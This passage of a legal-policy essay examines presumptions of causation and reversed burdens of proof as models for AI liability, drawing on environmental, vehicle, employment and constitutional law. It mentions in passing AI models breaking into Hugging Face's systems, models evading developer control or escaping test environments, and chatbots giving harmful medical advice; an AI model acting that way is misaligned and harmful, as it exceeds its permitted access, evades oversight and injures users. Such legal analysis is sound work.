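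These figures show less about the presumption than they seem to. *De uitleg en toepassing van het wettelijke bewijsvermoeden door het IMG* (Hermans, Hooijer and Schuite, 2021) described the presumption as the core of the institute's method for assessing claims. The institute has since stopped investigating causation for damage up to €60,000, about ten times the average payment. Many owners can take a fixed €10,000 instead of an assessment. Some who received less in the past can have their payments topped up (Staatscourant, 2026). The government regards the money as a debt of honour, and accepts that some people will get too much and that it probably cannot recover the excess from the operator. The Raad van State attributes this generosity to Groningen's special situation rather than to the presumption.

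Even though causation is mostly presumed, the scheme is expensive to run. The Dutch government puts the handling cost at €0.39 for every euro paid out in 2024 and €0.47 in 2025. The figure for 2023 was €0.78, which the government calls unrepresentative because many claims were on hold that year.

A better test of the presumption came when the Dutch parliament asked the government to extend it to all mining in the country. Outside Groningen, a commission of experts investigates damage at no cost to the owner, who only has to send in a photograph. Between 2020 and 2024 it received 650 reports and found that mining had caused the damage in 14 of them. Most of the other buildings seem to have had foundation problems. Presuming that mining was responsible would therefore have been wrong in nearly 98 per cent of these cases.

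The Raad van State advised against the extension. Operators would have had to pay for an expert report on every crack and would often have won, disappointing owners whose hopes the law had raised. Where the experts couldn't find a cause, the operator would have had to compensate the owner anyway. It would also have been hard to decide which operator was liable if the whole country counted as the affected area. The council holds that a presumption needs support in the facts, and that a broader presumption needs a stronger justification.

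### A reversed burden that courts seldom apply

China has the broadest of the four rules. Article 1230 of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* requires whoever is accused of pollution to prove "that there is no causation between his act and the damage". *Procedures and Evidence*, a survey of climate litigation by the British research institute BIICL, found China to be the exception among 17 countries. The others generally leave the burden of proof with the party who asserts a fact.

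*Adjudicating environmental tort cases in China* (Zhang, 2021) examined 513 court decisions under earlier laws that already reversed the burden of proof. The courts usually cited the reversal, but in most cases victims still had to prove causation. Judges relied heavily on expert evaluation reports, so a victim who cannot obtain a favourable report may lose for lack of the evidence that the reversal was supposed to make unnecessary.

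In *Zeng Lingjun v. Guiyang Shuanghui Iron Steel Co. Ltd*, a farmer sued three upstream companies after his ducks died in large numbers and tests found cyanide in their livers. The court accepted that the law reversed the burden of proof, but held that the farmer first had to offer preliminary proof of causation. It dismissed the claim because he had not shown that the cyanide came from the defendants.

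The decision is hard on the farmer, but the court had a reason to require some evidence beyond the damage itself. If a dead duck were enough, its owner could sue every factory on the river and make each one prove that it didn't kill the bird. It is hard to decide how much evidence to require, and Chinese courts have applied several tests. Some require only proof that the defendant was polluting. Others require evidence that the pollution more likely than not caused the harm, which would be enough to win in England or America without reversing the burden of proof. Prosecutors in Zhejiang province objected to this kind of demand as early as the late 1990s. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, they argued that a court should have presumed that polluted water had killed a farm's tadpoles.

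Cases about human health have gone no better. Sun and Sun (2020), in *Empirical study of the dilemma regarding preliminary proof of causality*, argue that such litigation fails to protect victims because their burden of proof is so heavy. An environmental lawyer writing for Dialogue Earth describes spending three years trying to get a Hunan court to hear a claim against a mining company. The court refused, apparently because it feared more claims would follow.

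China adopted a new Ecological and Environmental Code in 2026, but Carnwath and Zhu (2026) expect it to reinforce courts' current approach to climate-related cases rather than change it much. The Chinese experience suggests that a similar rule for AI should state what the claimant must show before the burden shifts. Otherwise judges have to decide, and cautious judges may require most of what the claimant had to prove before the burden was reversed.

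### Why precaution is a different matter

A presumption like Groningen's is no use against a hazard that nobody understands yet. Groningen's took effect 23 years after the argument about the earthquakes had ended. For newer hazards, environmental lawyers turn to the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, states it cautiously: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

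The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH, applies a version of this reversed burden of proof. Under a rule officially titled "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must, with some exceptions, register it before putting it on the market and provide information about its properties and safe use. Larger quantities require more information.

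People often call it a reversed burden of proof when a company must produce safety data before anyone has shown that its substance is dangerous. That is true in a loose sense, but the rule decides whether the company may sell the substance, while a lawsuit decides whether the substance harmed a particular person. Missing data can keep a solvent off the market without showing that it made a particular worker ill, and a solvent with a complete safety file may still have made someone ill. Too much precaution also deprives everyone of a useful product, whereas a mistaken presumption in a lawsuit makes one company pay for damage it did not cause.

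Chong and Chen (2026), in *预防性环境民事公益诉讼的制度证成及法律适用*, discuss Chinese lawsuits that seek to prevent environmental damage. They propose that the claimant provide preliminary evidence of a major risk, and that the defendant then have to disprove the causal link to a high degree of probability. They also want courts to keep these cases separate from ordinary pollution claims and apply different rules of proof.

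For AI, precaution means tests before release and powers to halt a system. Someone could support both and still think it wrong to make a developer compensate a user whose illness nobody has traced to the system. Someone could also reasonably favour letting developers release what they like and holding them liable for the damage afterwards.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

Pennsylvania's survey has the clearest counterpart, a measurement of how the assistant behaved before the update. It would not protect the developer quite as well as the survey protects a driller. A sample from a landowner's well can show that the pollution in that well predates the drilling, but a baseline for the assistant is only a rate. It can show that the assistant was already giving wrong doses, but not that this user would have received one without the update.

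The distance limit is harder to replace. Gas wells are less likely to pollute water that is further away, so the limit separates likely victims from unlikely ones. Users of an assistant are all equally close to it, so distance cannot separate them in the same way. The date of a conversation identifies the version that produced the answer, which gives a time limit of a kind, but someone may act on an answer within the hour or come to harm after months of conversations.

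A match between the hazard and the harm may be a better substitute. *Umweltschutz durch Umwelthaftung*, a presentation from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, cites a 2010 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice let authorities presume that a plant had caused pollution if it was close to the pollution and used substances that matched the pollutants. Similarly, if the updated assistant tends to confuse two particular medicines and the user's transcript contains that confusion, the match is good evidence that the update was responsible. An ordinary dosing error would not match that known tendency.

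The Groningen reasoning depends on most of the damage having one cause, but the update accounts for only 37.5 per cent of the reports in the bad month. On the same assumptions, the rough threshold for the presumption to be right in most cases is 400 reports a month, double the normal 200.

The user may not need to mention the update, though, if the law also adopts the rest of the environmental model. All four schemes accompany rules that make the operator responsible without proof of fault, so a claimant who benefits from the presumption has already established most of the case. If a developer were liable without fault for wrong doses, the user would only have to connect the dose with the illness, since the transcript already shows the dose. If the law adopted only the presumption of causation and kept the requirement of fault or defect, the user would still have to prove what went wrong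 with the assistant, which is what outsiders find hardest. Environmental presumptions mostly deal with uncertainty about what happened to the fumes after they left the chimney, whereas in AI cases the worst uncertainty is usually about what happened inside the system.

Germany's exceptions would probably defeat this user's claim. People fall ill for many reasons, so a developer could nearly always name something else capable of causing the illness. It could also argue that it had complied with its operating duties, and few detailed duties yet exist for general chat assistants. An exception for compliance makes more sense for a chemical plant, whose permit may specify what it can emit.

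Any scheme would also have to deal with evidence that the claimant holds. A developer has the logs but not the user's medical history, just as a gas company has not seen inside the house. Under the Dutch law, owners can rely on the presumption only if they show the operator any relevant documents they have about the building and give it a proper chance to inspect the damage. Pennsylvania's defence for refused access serves the same purpose. An AI version might require the user to hand over medical records and other conversations with the assistant, which is fair to the developer, but some people would drop the claim rather than disclose them.

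### Superfund and the AI supply chain

One company may build an AI assistant on another's model, using data from a third. Superfund, a 1980 American statute that makes companies pay to clean up polluted sites, addresses damage with several contributors. The government can pursue a site's owners and operators, and companies that sent their waste there, without proving whose waste leaked.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes Superfund as one model for AI. He divides the process that produces an AI output into layers, from choosing what the system should optimise, through training and deployment, to the user's prompt and the supervision afterwards. People make deliberate choices at every layer, so he thinks even emergent behaviour can be traced to somebody's decisions. Each contributor would be liable for its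 share and would have the burden of showing otherwise.

Superfund is harsher than that. Courts have generally held each company liable for the whole cost of the clean-up unless it can prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the others. This helps whoever is owed the money, because they need to find only one solvent contributor, but it can be very hard on minor contributors. Under a similar rule for AI, a firm that supplied a small part of the training data might have to pay for all the damage.

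Dividing liability would also be harder for AI. At a waste site, a court can start from how much each company dumped and how toxic it was. Hilbert would instead weigh how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output, and how specific those intentions were. This is a sensible way to think about blame, but these factors can't be measured in units. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant's wrong dose came more from the original training or from the deployer's instructions. If the burden is on the contributors and none of them can prove its share, a court following Superfund would hold each of them liable for the full amount.

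The analogy fits some harms better than others, because Superfund covers clean-up and damage to natural resources but does not compensate people whom the pollution made ill. The closest AI equivalent to clean-up costs may be Hugging Face's costs for investigating and repairing its systems after the break-in. Those costs would be hard to recover under either American negligence law or the EU's product liability rules, so a clean-up statute for AI intrusions could fill a gap.

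For injured users, Hilbert suggests a second rule, a rebuttable presumption of defect whenever an AI system causes harm of a foreseeable kind. The developer would have to show both that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This reverses the burden of proof, although it is called a presumption, and it applies very broadly. Developers know that assistants sometimes give bad medical advice, so any illness caused by a wrong dose would qualify, whether or not the number of reports had risen. A rise would matter when the developer tried to rebut the presumption, because the user could point to the version that the developer had replaced a month earlier as a safer reasonable design.

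## Making an abnormal failure rate a case to answer

A rise in failures counts for much more in American vehicle safety law, where the government can make a case against a car maker largely from the number of failures. Similarly, American employment law may require an employer to justify a hiring test that rejects too many women, even if the employer never meant to exclude anyone.

### Broken wheels

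The vehicle rule comes from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. About 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks from the early 1960s had a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with campers. The government wanted GM to warn every owner, as the law required if the wheels had a safety defect. It collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the count to 1,503.

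The trial judge held that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM argued that only failures within its own load limits should count. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes careless treatment that a maker should expect, such as some overloading. It does not include ordinary wear, or abuse that nobody could reasonably foresee, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds.

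"Significant" means only more than a trivial number, and the failures need not be a substantial percentage of the parts sold. GM had fitted 810,000 of the wheels, so even the higher estimate of failures comes to less than 0.2 per cent. Courts also have to consider how often comparable parts fail and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

The government must prove that a significant number of failures occurred and that they create an unreasonable risk. It must also rule out age and wear, but for a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the number of failures is enough. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal use, and the burdens of production and persuasion both move to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to prove gross and unforeseeable abuse, and it loses if the cause stays in doubt. This reverses the burden of proof only on the question of why the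 parts failed, though the D.C. Circuit called it a presumption.

GM still won the appeal. Some of the government's own statements described heavily overloaded trucks, one weighing 9,700 pounds with its load, so the court held that GM was entitled to a trial on its defence.

The government has little to prove under this rule, partly because the statute covers defects "in performance". A bad record is enough to show such a defect, so nobody has to find out what was wrong with the wheel. The remedy is also mild. GM had to send warnings, and since 1974 manufacturers have generally had to pay for repairs as well, but neither duty compensates anyone for an injury. The D.C. Circuit described the statute as preventive and held that the law of damages did not control its meaning. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for making an AI developer warn its users or fix an update, but a weaker one for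 making it pay a user who fell ill.

The treatment of abuse would carry over well to AI. GM's lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". It is just as well known that people ask chatbots vague questions and forget to mention the other medicines they take. A developer under this rule would have to allow for such use, and could answer the case only by proving that the failures came from misuse it had no reason to expect.

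The rule works less well when it is unclear what counts as a failure. In the 1980s the government sued GM over its 1980 X-cars, alleging that the rear wheels locked too early under braking. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for GM on every defect claim in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). Any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, so a skid does not by itself show that the brakes failed. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit agreed in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). It called the government's circumstantial evidence "starkly different" from the broken wheels, which had been "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect".

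A chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose has clearly failed, because anyone can check the dose against a reference book. A user's report of harmful advice is less clear evidence of a failure, since the user's health and the way they followed the advice may have contributed to the harm. Someone would have to sort through the 320 reports about the assistant before a court could treat them as 320 failures.

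### Waymo and the school buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that enforces this law, has been investigating Waymo's driverless cars since October 2025, after one of them drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that similar earlier incidents were likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

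Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a clear account of an emergent fault. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on, even though nobody had programmed it to pass school buses.

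Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in the rate of such events, and the company decided on a fix less than six weeks after the first known case. It updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. This real case closely resembles the assistant's bad month and shows that a developer with good monitoring can sometimes trace an abnormal rate to its cause quite quickly.

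Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if the rate had fallen sharply. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell without the totals and the mileage.

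At least one later incident had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin in January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

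The worker's mistake might not help Waymo much under the 1975 rule, since it was hardly abuse by an owner. The five other vehicles might help more if a court decided that human drivers were the right comparison. Waymo's safety board looked at figures on human drivers and still decided on the recall. No court has had to decide any of this, and a query doesn't establish that the fix failed.

### When a hiring test rejects too many women

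The employment rule, known as disparate impact, dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held the requirements unlawful without requiring proof that the company intended to discriminate.

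Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb for the trigger. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a screening program advances 200 of 500 men (40 per cent) and 112 of 400 women (28 per cent). The ratio is 28 / 40 = 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold. The program would have had to advance at least 128 women to meet the rule.

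| Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 500 | 112 of 400 | 0.70 | Yes | Hardly |
| 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | Yes | Easily |
| 20,000 of 50,000 | 17,000 of 50,000 | 0.85 | No | No |

The second employer would meet the rule if it advanced one more woman. The third already meets it, though chance could not plausibly produce such a gap among so many people. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count when the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count when it is significant both statistically and in practice. Hiring software handles so many applications that the third case could be common.

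The claimant must prove the disparity and that a particular practice caused it. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 1989 the Supreme Court reduced this to a burden of production, which an employer could meet by offering some evidence of a legitimate reason. Congress put the burden of persuasion back on the employer in 1991. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

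Unlike under the GM rule, the employer can admit that its test produces the disparity and still win by justifying the test. It usually does this with a study of whether people who score well also do the job well, which it can commission before using the test. The 1991 law also lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. That could help against a model whose developer can't say which features of an application counted.

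Applicants may also be able to sue the developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The main rulings so far have concerned who may sue and for what, not whether the software discriminates. The defence to the age claim is easier to establish than business necessity, since the defendant only has to prove it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

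The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it the lowest priority, arguing that it pushes employers to weigh race and sex to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, then moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Trump's argument has some force, because adjusting the results is easier than validating a test. But an employer's intent is often hard to prove, and software has no intent. An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 law, so applicants can still sue, but they now have to gather the statistics with little government help.

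### Presuming that opaque AI malfunctions

In a 2025 article in the *American University Law Review*, legal scholars Hiller and Sewell propose that courts adopt a rebuttable presumption of AI malfunction. It would apply when someone uses an advanced, opaque AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption and would have a duty to explain how the system reached its decisions. Hiller and Sewell then extend this to a presumption of disparate impact and apply it to a current lawsuit over AI in hiring.

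None of the three conditions requires statistics, so a rejected applicant would not need the selection rates for men and women. That helps when the employer and the vendor hold those figures. But the presumption would also cover an opaque system that had treated everyone fairly. Hiller and Sewell defend this partly on grounds of probability, since they think certain forms of AI are biased as well as opaque. That may be true of many systems, but it is a much more general reason for a presumption than the 436 broken wheels were.

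The proposal would probably move only the burden of production. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption in a civil case leaves the burden of persuasion where it was unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise, and Hiller and Sewell want judges to make this change without new legislation. A vendor could rebut the presumption with credible evidence of how its system ranks applicants, and the applicant would still have to persuade the court. A vendor that doesn't understand its own model would find this harder, unless the court also accepted evidence about results, such as similar selection rates for every group.

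This presumption would do little to help the user who took a wrong dose, because an assistant that answers a question about medicines gives advice, and the user decides whether to follow it.

### Orders to stop a system

Compensation comes too late for some harms, and a regulator may want to stop a system before anyone can prove much about it. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the first duties on the provider, its term for a developer that puts a system on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, and it must not alter the system until it has informed the authorities if the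 change might obscure the cause.

A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it without waiting for an order. A national authority can also evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to consider the system a risk. The authority can order the same measures if it finds a breach, and it can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

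General chat assistants mostly fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider can try to rebut this presumption. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

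The European authority therefore has to give grounds for an order, but it does not have to convince a judge first. The provider must already have documents showing that its system complies, and must challenge the order itself if it disagrees. This is less strict than the precautionary rule for chemicals, under which a company cannot sell without safety data, but the provider must still produce much of the evidence.

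A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in the US Congress would instead put the burden of persuasion on the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the text, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington would decide, and that a model would stay available if the danger remained in doubt.

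Much of the government's evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk of this kind. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, so the government might have to prove its case largely with work the developer had paid for.

There is a reasonable argument for a demanding test, because blocking a model deprives everyone who uses it, and a government that could do so on suspicion might be tempted to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and says it has advocated them since June. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026),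 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism, though the wording it has promised to change concerns state laws.

The threshold would exclude most of the harms that people have suffered. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a cyberattack and models evading control, but it killed nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion, so the government would have had to prove what the models were about to do. An assistant that seriously injured 60 people a month by recommending wrong doses would not qualify, because bad medical advice is not one of the three listed sources of risk.

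Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but thinks the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

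These measures distribute the burden of proof differently. The risk assessments would require developers to produce evidence about every covered model, even if nothing had gone wrong. A large enough jump in ability would trigger the waiting period, without anyone having to prove danger. The burden under the power to block training would depend on how Congress drafted the law, and Amodei presents his essay as only an early outline. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

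A regulator can sometimes restrict a system instead of leaving it alone or shutting it down. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened the limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a remedy. In another recall, over closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving. The assistant's developer could similarly go back to the previous version, or have the assistant decline questions about doses until the developer had found the fault. Since restrictions like these are cheap and easy to reverse, a jump from 200 reports to 320 might justify ordering one even if it could not justify damages.

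## Two cases against a presumption: ordinary proof and liability without fault

Damages need a stronger justification than a temporary restriction, which a regulator can lift once the developer has found the problem. Some lawyers therefore think an injured user should prove the whole case in the ordinary way. Others would make the developer pay whether or not it was careless, so that nobody has to argue about its conduct. Either rule would make a presumption of fault unnecessary.

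A real lawsuit resembles the invented user's claim. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) reports that in October the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death.

### The case for ordinary proof

Once a case is under way, American claimants can already demand a developer's test results, emails and logs, question its engineers under oath, and hire experts to interpret the evidence. If a developer deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them out of the case, a federal court may presume that the records were unfavourable to it. That presumption is easier to defend than one based on a statistic, because it is based on something the developer did.

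Claimants have also found evidence of carelessness without a presumption. Before any court had ordered disclosure, the Raine family alleged in their complaint that OpenAI had rushed a launch, and Ramakrishnan found similar allegations in many other complaints over suicides and homicides.

Courts have also held companies responsible for their AI systems under existing law. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google was liable for the AI summaries in its search results, as Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026). Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Two years earlier, Air Canada had lost a case after refusing a discount its chatbot had promised. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity,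 responsible for its own actions.

These rulings are good evidence that a company cannot disown what its system writes, but weaker evidence that claimants can prove carelessness, because anyone can check whether a summary is false or a promise was broken without looking inside a model. German courts can also order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault, though they generally require fault before awarding damages.

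The best argument for ordinary proof is fairness to the developer. Reports of harmful advice might rise in the month of an update because of a newspaper story, a flu season or a new group of users. Under a reversed burden, a developer that can't show whether any of these explains the rise must pay for harm it may not have caused, based on a correlation. A legislature should have some reason to think that developers are usually responsible before it adopts such a rule.

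Jamie Lanphear, a defence lawyer at Reed Smith, makes a related criticism of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would let courts infer a defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one. She argues that nobody can yet say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, because the result depends on the training data, safeguards, setting and prompt. She also objects that the bill would not make claimants rule out other reasonable causes, as many state courts do, and that breaking a safety rule would establish a defect outright, whereas under the European directive it only creates a presumption of one. The bill's findings cite the deaths of teenagers in cases that no court had decided.

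Her point about "ordinarily" is a good one for a mildly wrong dose, but not for a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide. And if experts can't say how a model ordinarily fails, it will be even harder for a claimant to prove a defect without any inference.

### Letting contracts divide the risk

The policy writer Dean Ball would leave foreseeable risks to contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI agents negotiating terms for each commercial use of another AI agent. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover and offer a hospital much less. Legislators would set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

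Software companies now disclaim nearly all liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate. Ball firmly defends this practice for traditional software, but is not sure how much longer it should last for AI. He thinks relying on it is the riskiest course for AI developers, because judges could impose strict liability at any time. He doesn't expect contracts to be adequate for catastrophes, and suggests that collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, might eventually cover them.

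A contract could also assign the burden of proof in advance. A hospital and a developer might agree that if wrong doses rise by half after an update, the developer pays unless it can show that the update did not cause the increase. Both would know the trigger and could account for the risk in the price. This would be fairer than a presumption that a judge devises after the event.

The proposal is much less convincing for people outside the contract. Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's models test their hacking skills on its computers. Ball would have contracts include payments to injured third parties, but bystanders don't take part in negotiating those contracts, and the shield might leave them nobody else to sue. Even with minimum terms, an ordinary user of a chat assistant is unlikely to bargain over evidence.

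### What the American Constitution allows

A developer could also challenge a presumption as unconstitutional. The US Constitution bars the federal government and the states from taking property without due process of law, and railways once used this rule to challenge laws that presumed them negligent.

Mississippi treated an injury from a moving train as initial proof that the railway had been careless. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910) because it met two requirements: "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed", and a fair chance for the railway to answer. The railway only had to produce some evidence of care, after which the inference disappeared and the jury decided on all the evidence.

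Georgia's law was harsher. When a train hit a truck at a level crossing and killed the driver, the law presumed the railway was negligent and counted that presumption as evidence against the railway's witnesses. The Court struck this down in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929). A collision at a crossing might be the fault of the railway, the driver, both or nobody, so the accident alone gave no reason to blame the railway.

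*Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) concerned a federal law that made coal companies compensate miners disabled by black lung disease. If a miner with the disease had worked underground for ten years, the law presumed that mining had caused it, though the company could try to prove otherwise. If X-rays showed the most advanced form of the disease, the law presumed that the miner was totally disabled, and the company could not dispute it. The Supreme Court upheld both presumptions. Long exposure to coal dust made the first rational, and Congress could choose how many years to require. The second was in effect a rule about who was entitled to compensation, which Congress was free to make.

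The Court has never overruled *Henderson*, but it has become far more deferential to economic legislation. In another 1976 case, *Lavine v. Milne*, it said that who bears the burden of persuasion is not normally a constitutional issue outside criminal law. A law that required developers only to produce evidence after an abnormal rise in harm would almost certainly survive a constitutional challenge.

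A reversed burden is riskier, and how risky depends on which fact the law presumes. A jump from 200 reports to 320 is a rational basis for presuming that the update made the assistant more dangerous. It is a poorer basis for presuming that the update hurt one particular user, since on those figures the chance is only 37.5 per cent. It is a still weaker basis for presuming that the developer was careless. A legislature could avoid that last problem by making the developer strictly liable, because the court would then not need to presume fault.

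### The case for dropping fault

American product law adopted liability without negligence partly because of secrecy. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for a waitress whose hand was injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The majority relied on res ipsa loquitur. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but wanted manufacturers to be liable without negligence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that manufacturing processes are "frequently valuable secrets", which the public can neither see nor understand. That description fits the training of an AI model at least as well.

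The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because a judge or jury would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. He also argues that AI developers take the profits from their systems but leave some of the risk with other people, so they will take too much risk unless they have to pay for the damage.

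Negligence law does not fully correct this, because courts ask narrow questions about care. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. A strictly liable developer has to consider whether to build the system, because it pays for the damage even if it took care.

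Ramakrishnan disputes this account of negligence. He points out that a company can be negligent simply by releasing a product that is too dangerous to release, as Pennsylvania's highest court held in a 2014 case about a diet drug. In every case he found involving an AI developer, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's dangerous behaviour.

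He is probably right about flagrant misbehaviour, since few juries would sympathise with a company that knowingly released a model it could not control. The drug case is less helpful to someone hurt by a subtle error. Drug companies run clinical trials that measure a drug's risk against its benefit, but a jury may have no comparable estimate for an AI assistant.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, relies on an older form of strict liability, which covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and comes from the 1868 English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*. Under that case, anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape, however careful they were. In The Conversation, Desai argues that this rule fits AI software that escapes an isolated test environment. Porcaro (2026) made a similar proposal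 in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that nobody can remove all of the risk advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure.

Desai admits that the doctrine covers only activities that are not in common usage. A chat assistant with 100 million conversations a month is plainly in common usage, so the doctrine would not help the user who took a wrong dose. He thinks lawyers could meet the condition for rogue models that most people cannot use. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities will soon be common, and that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The second objection would not have helped OpenAI, which was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face.

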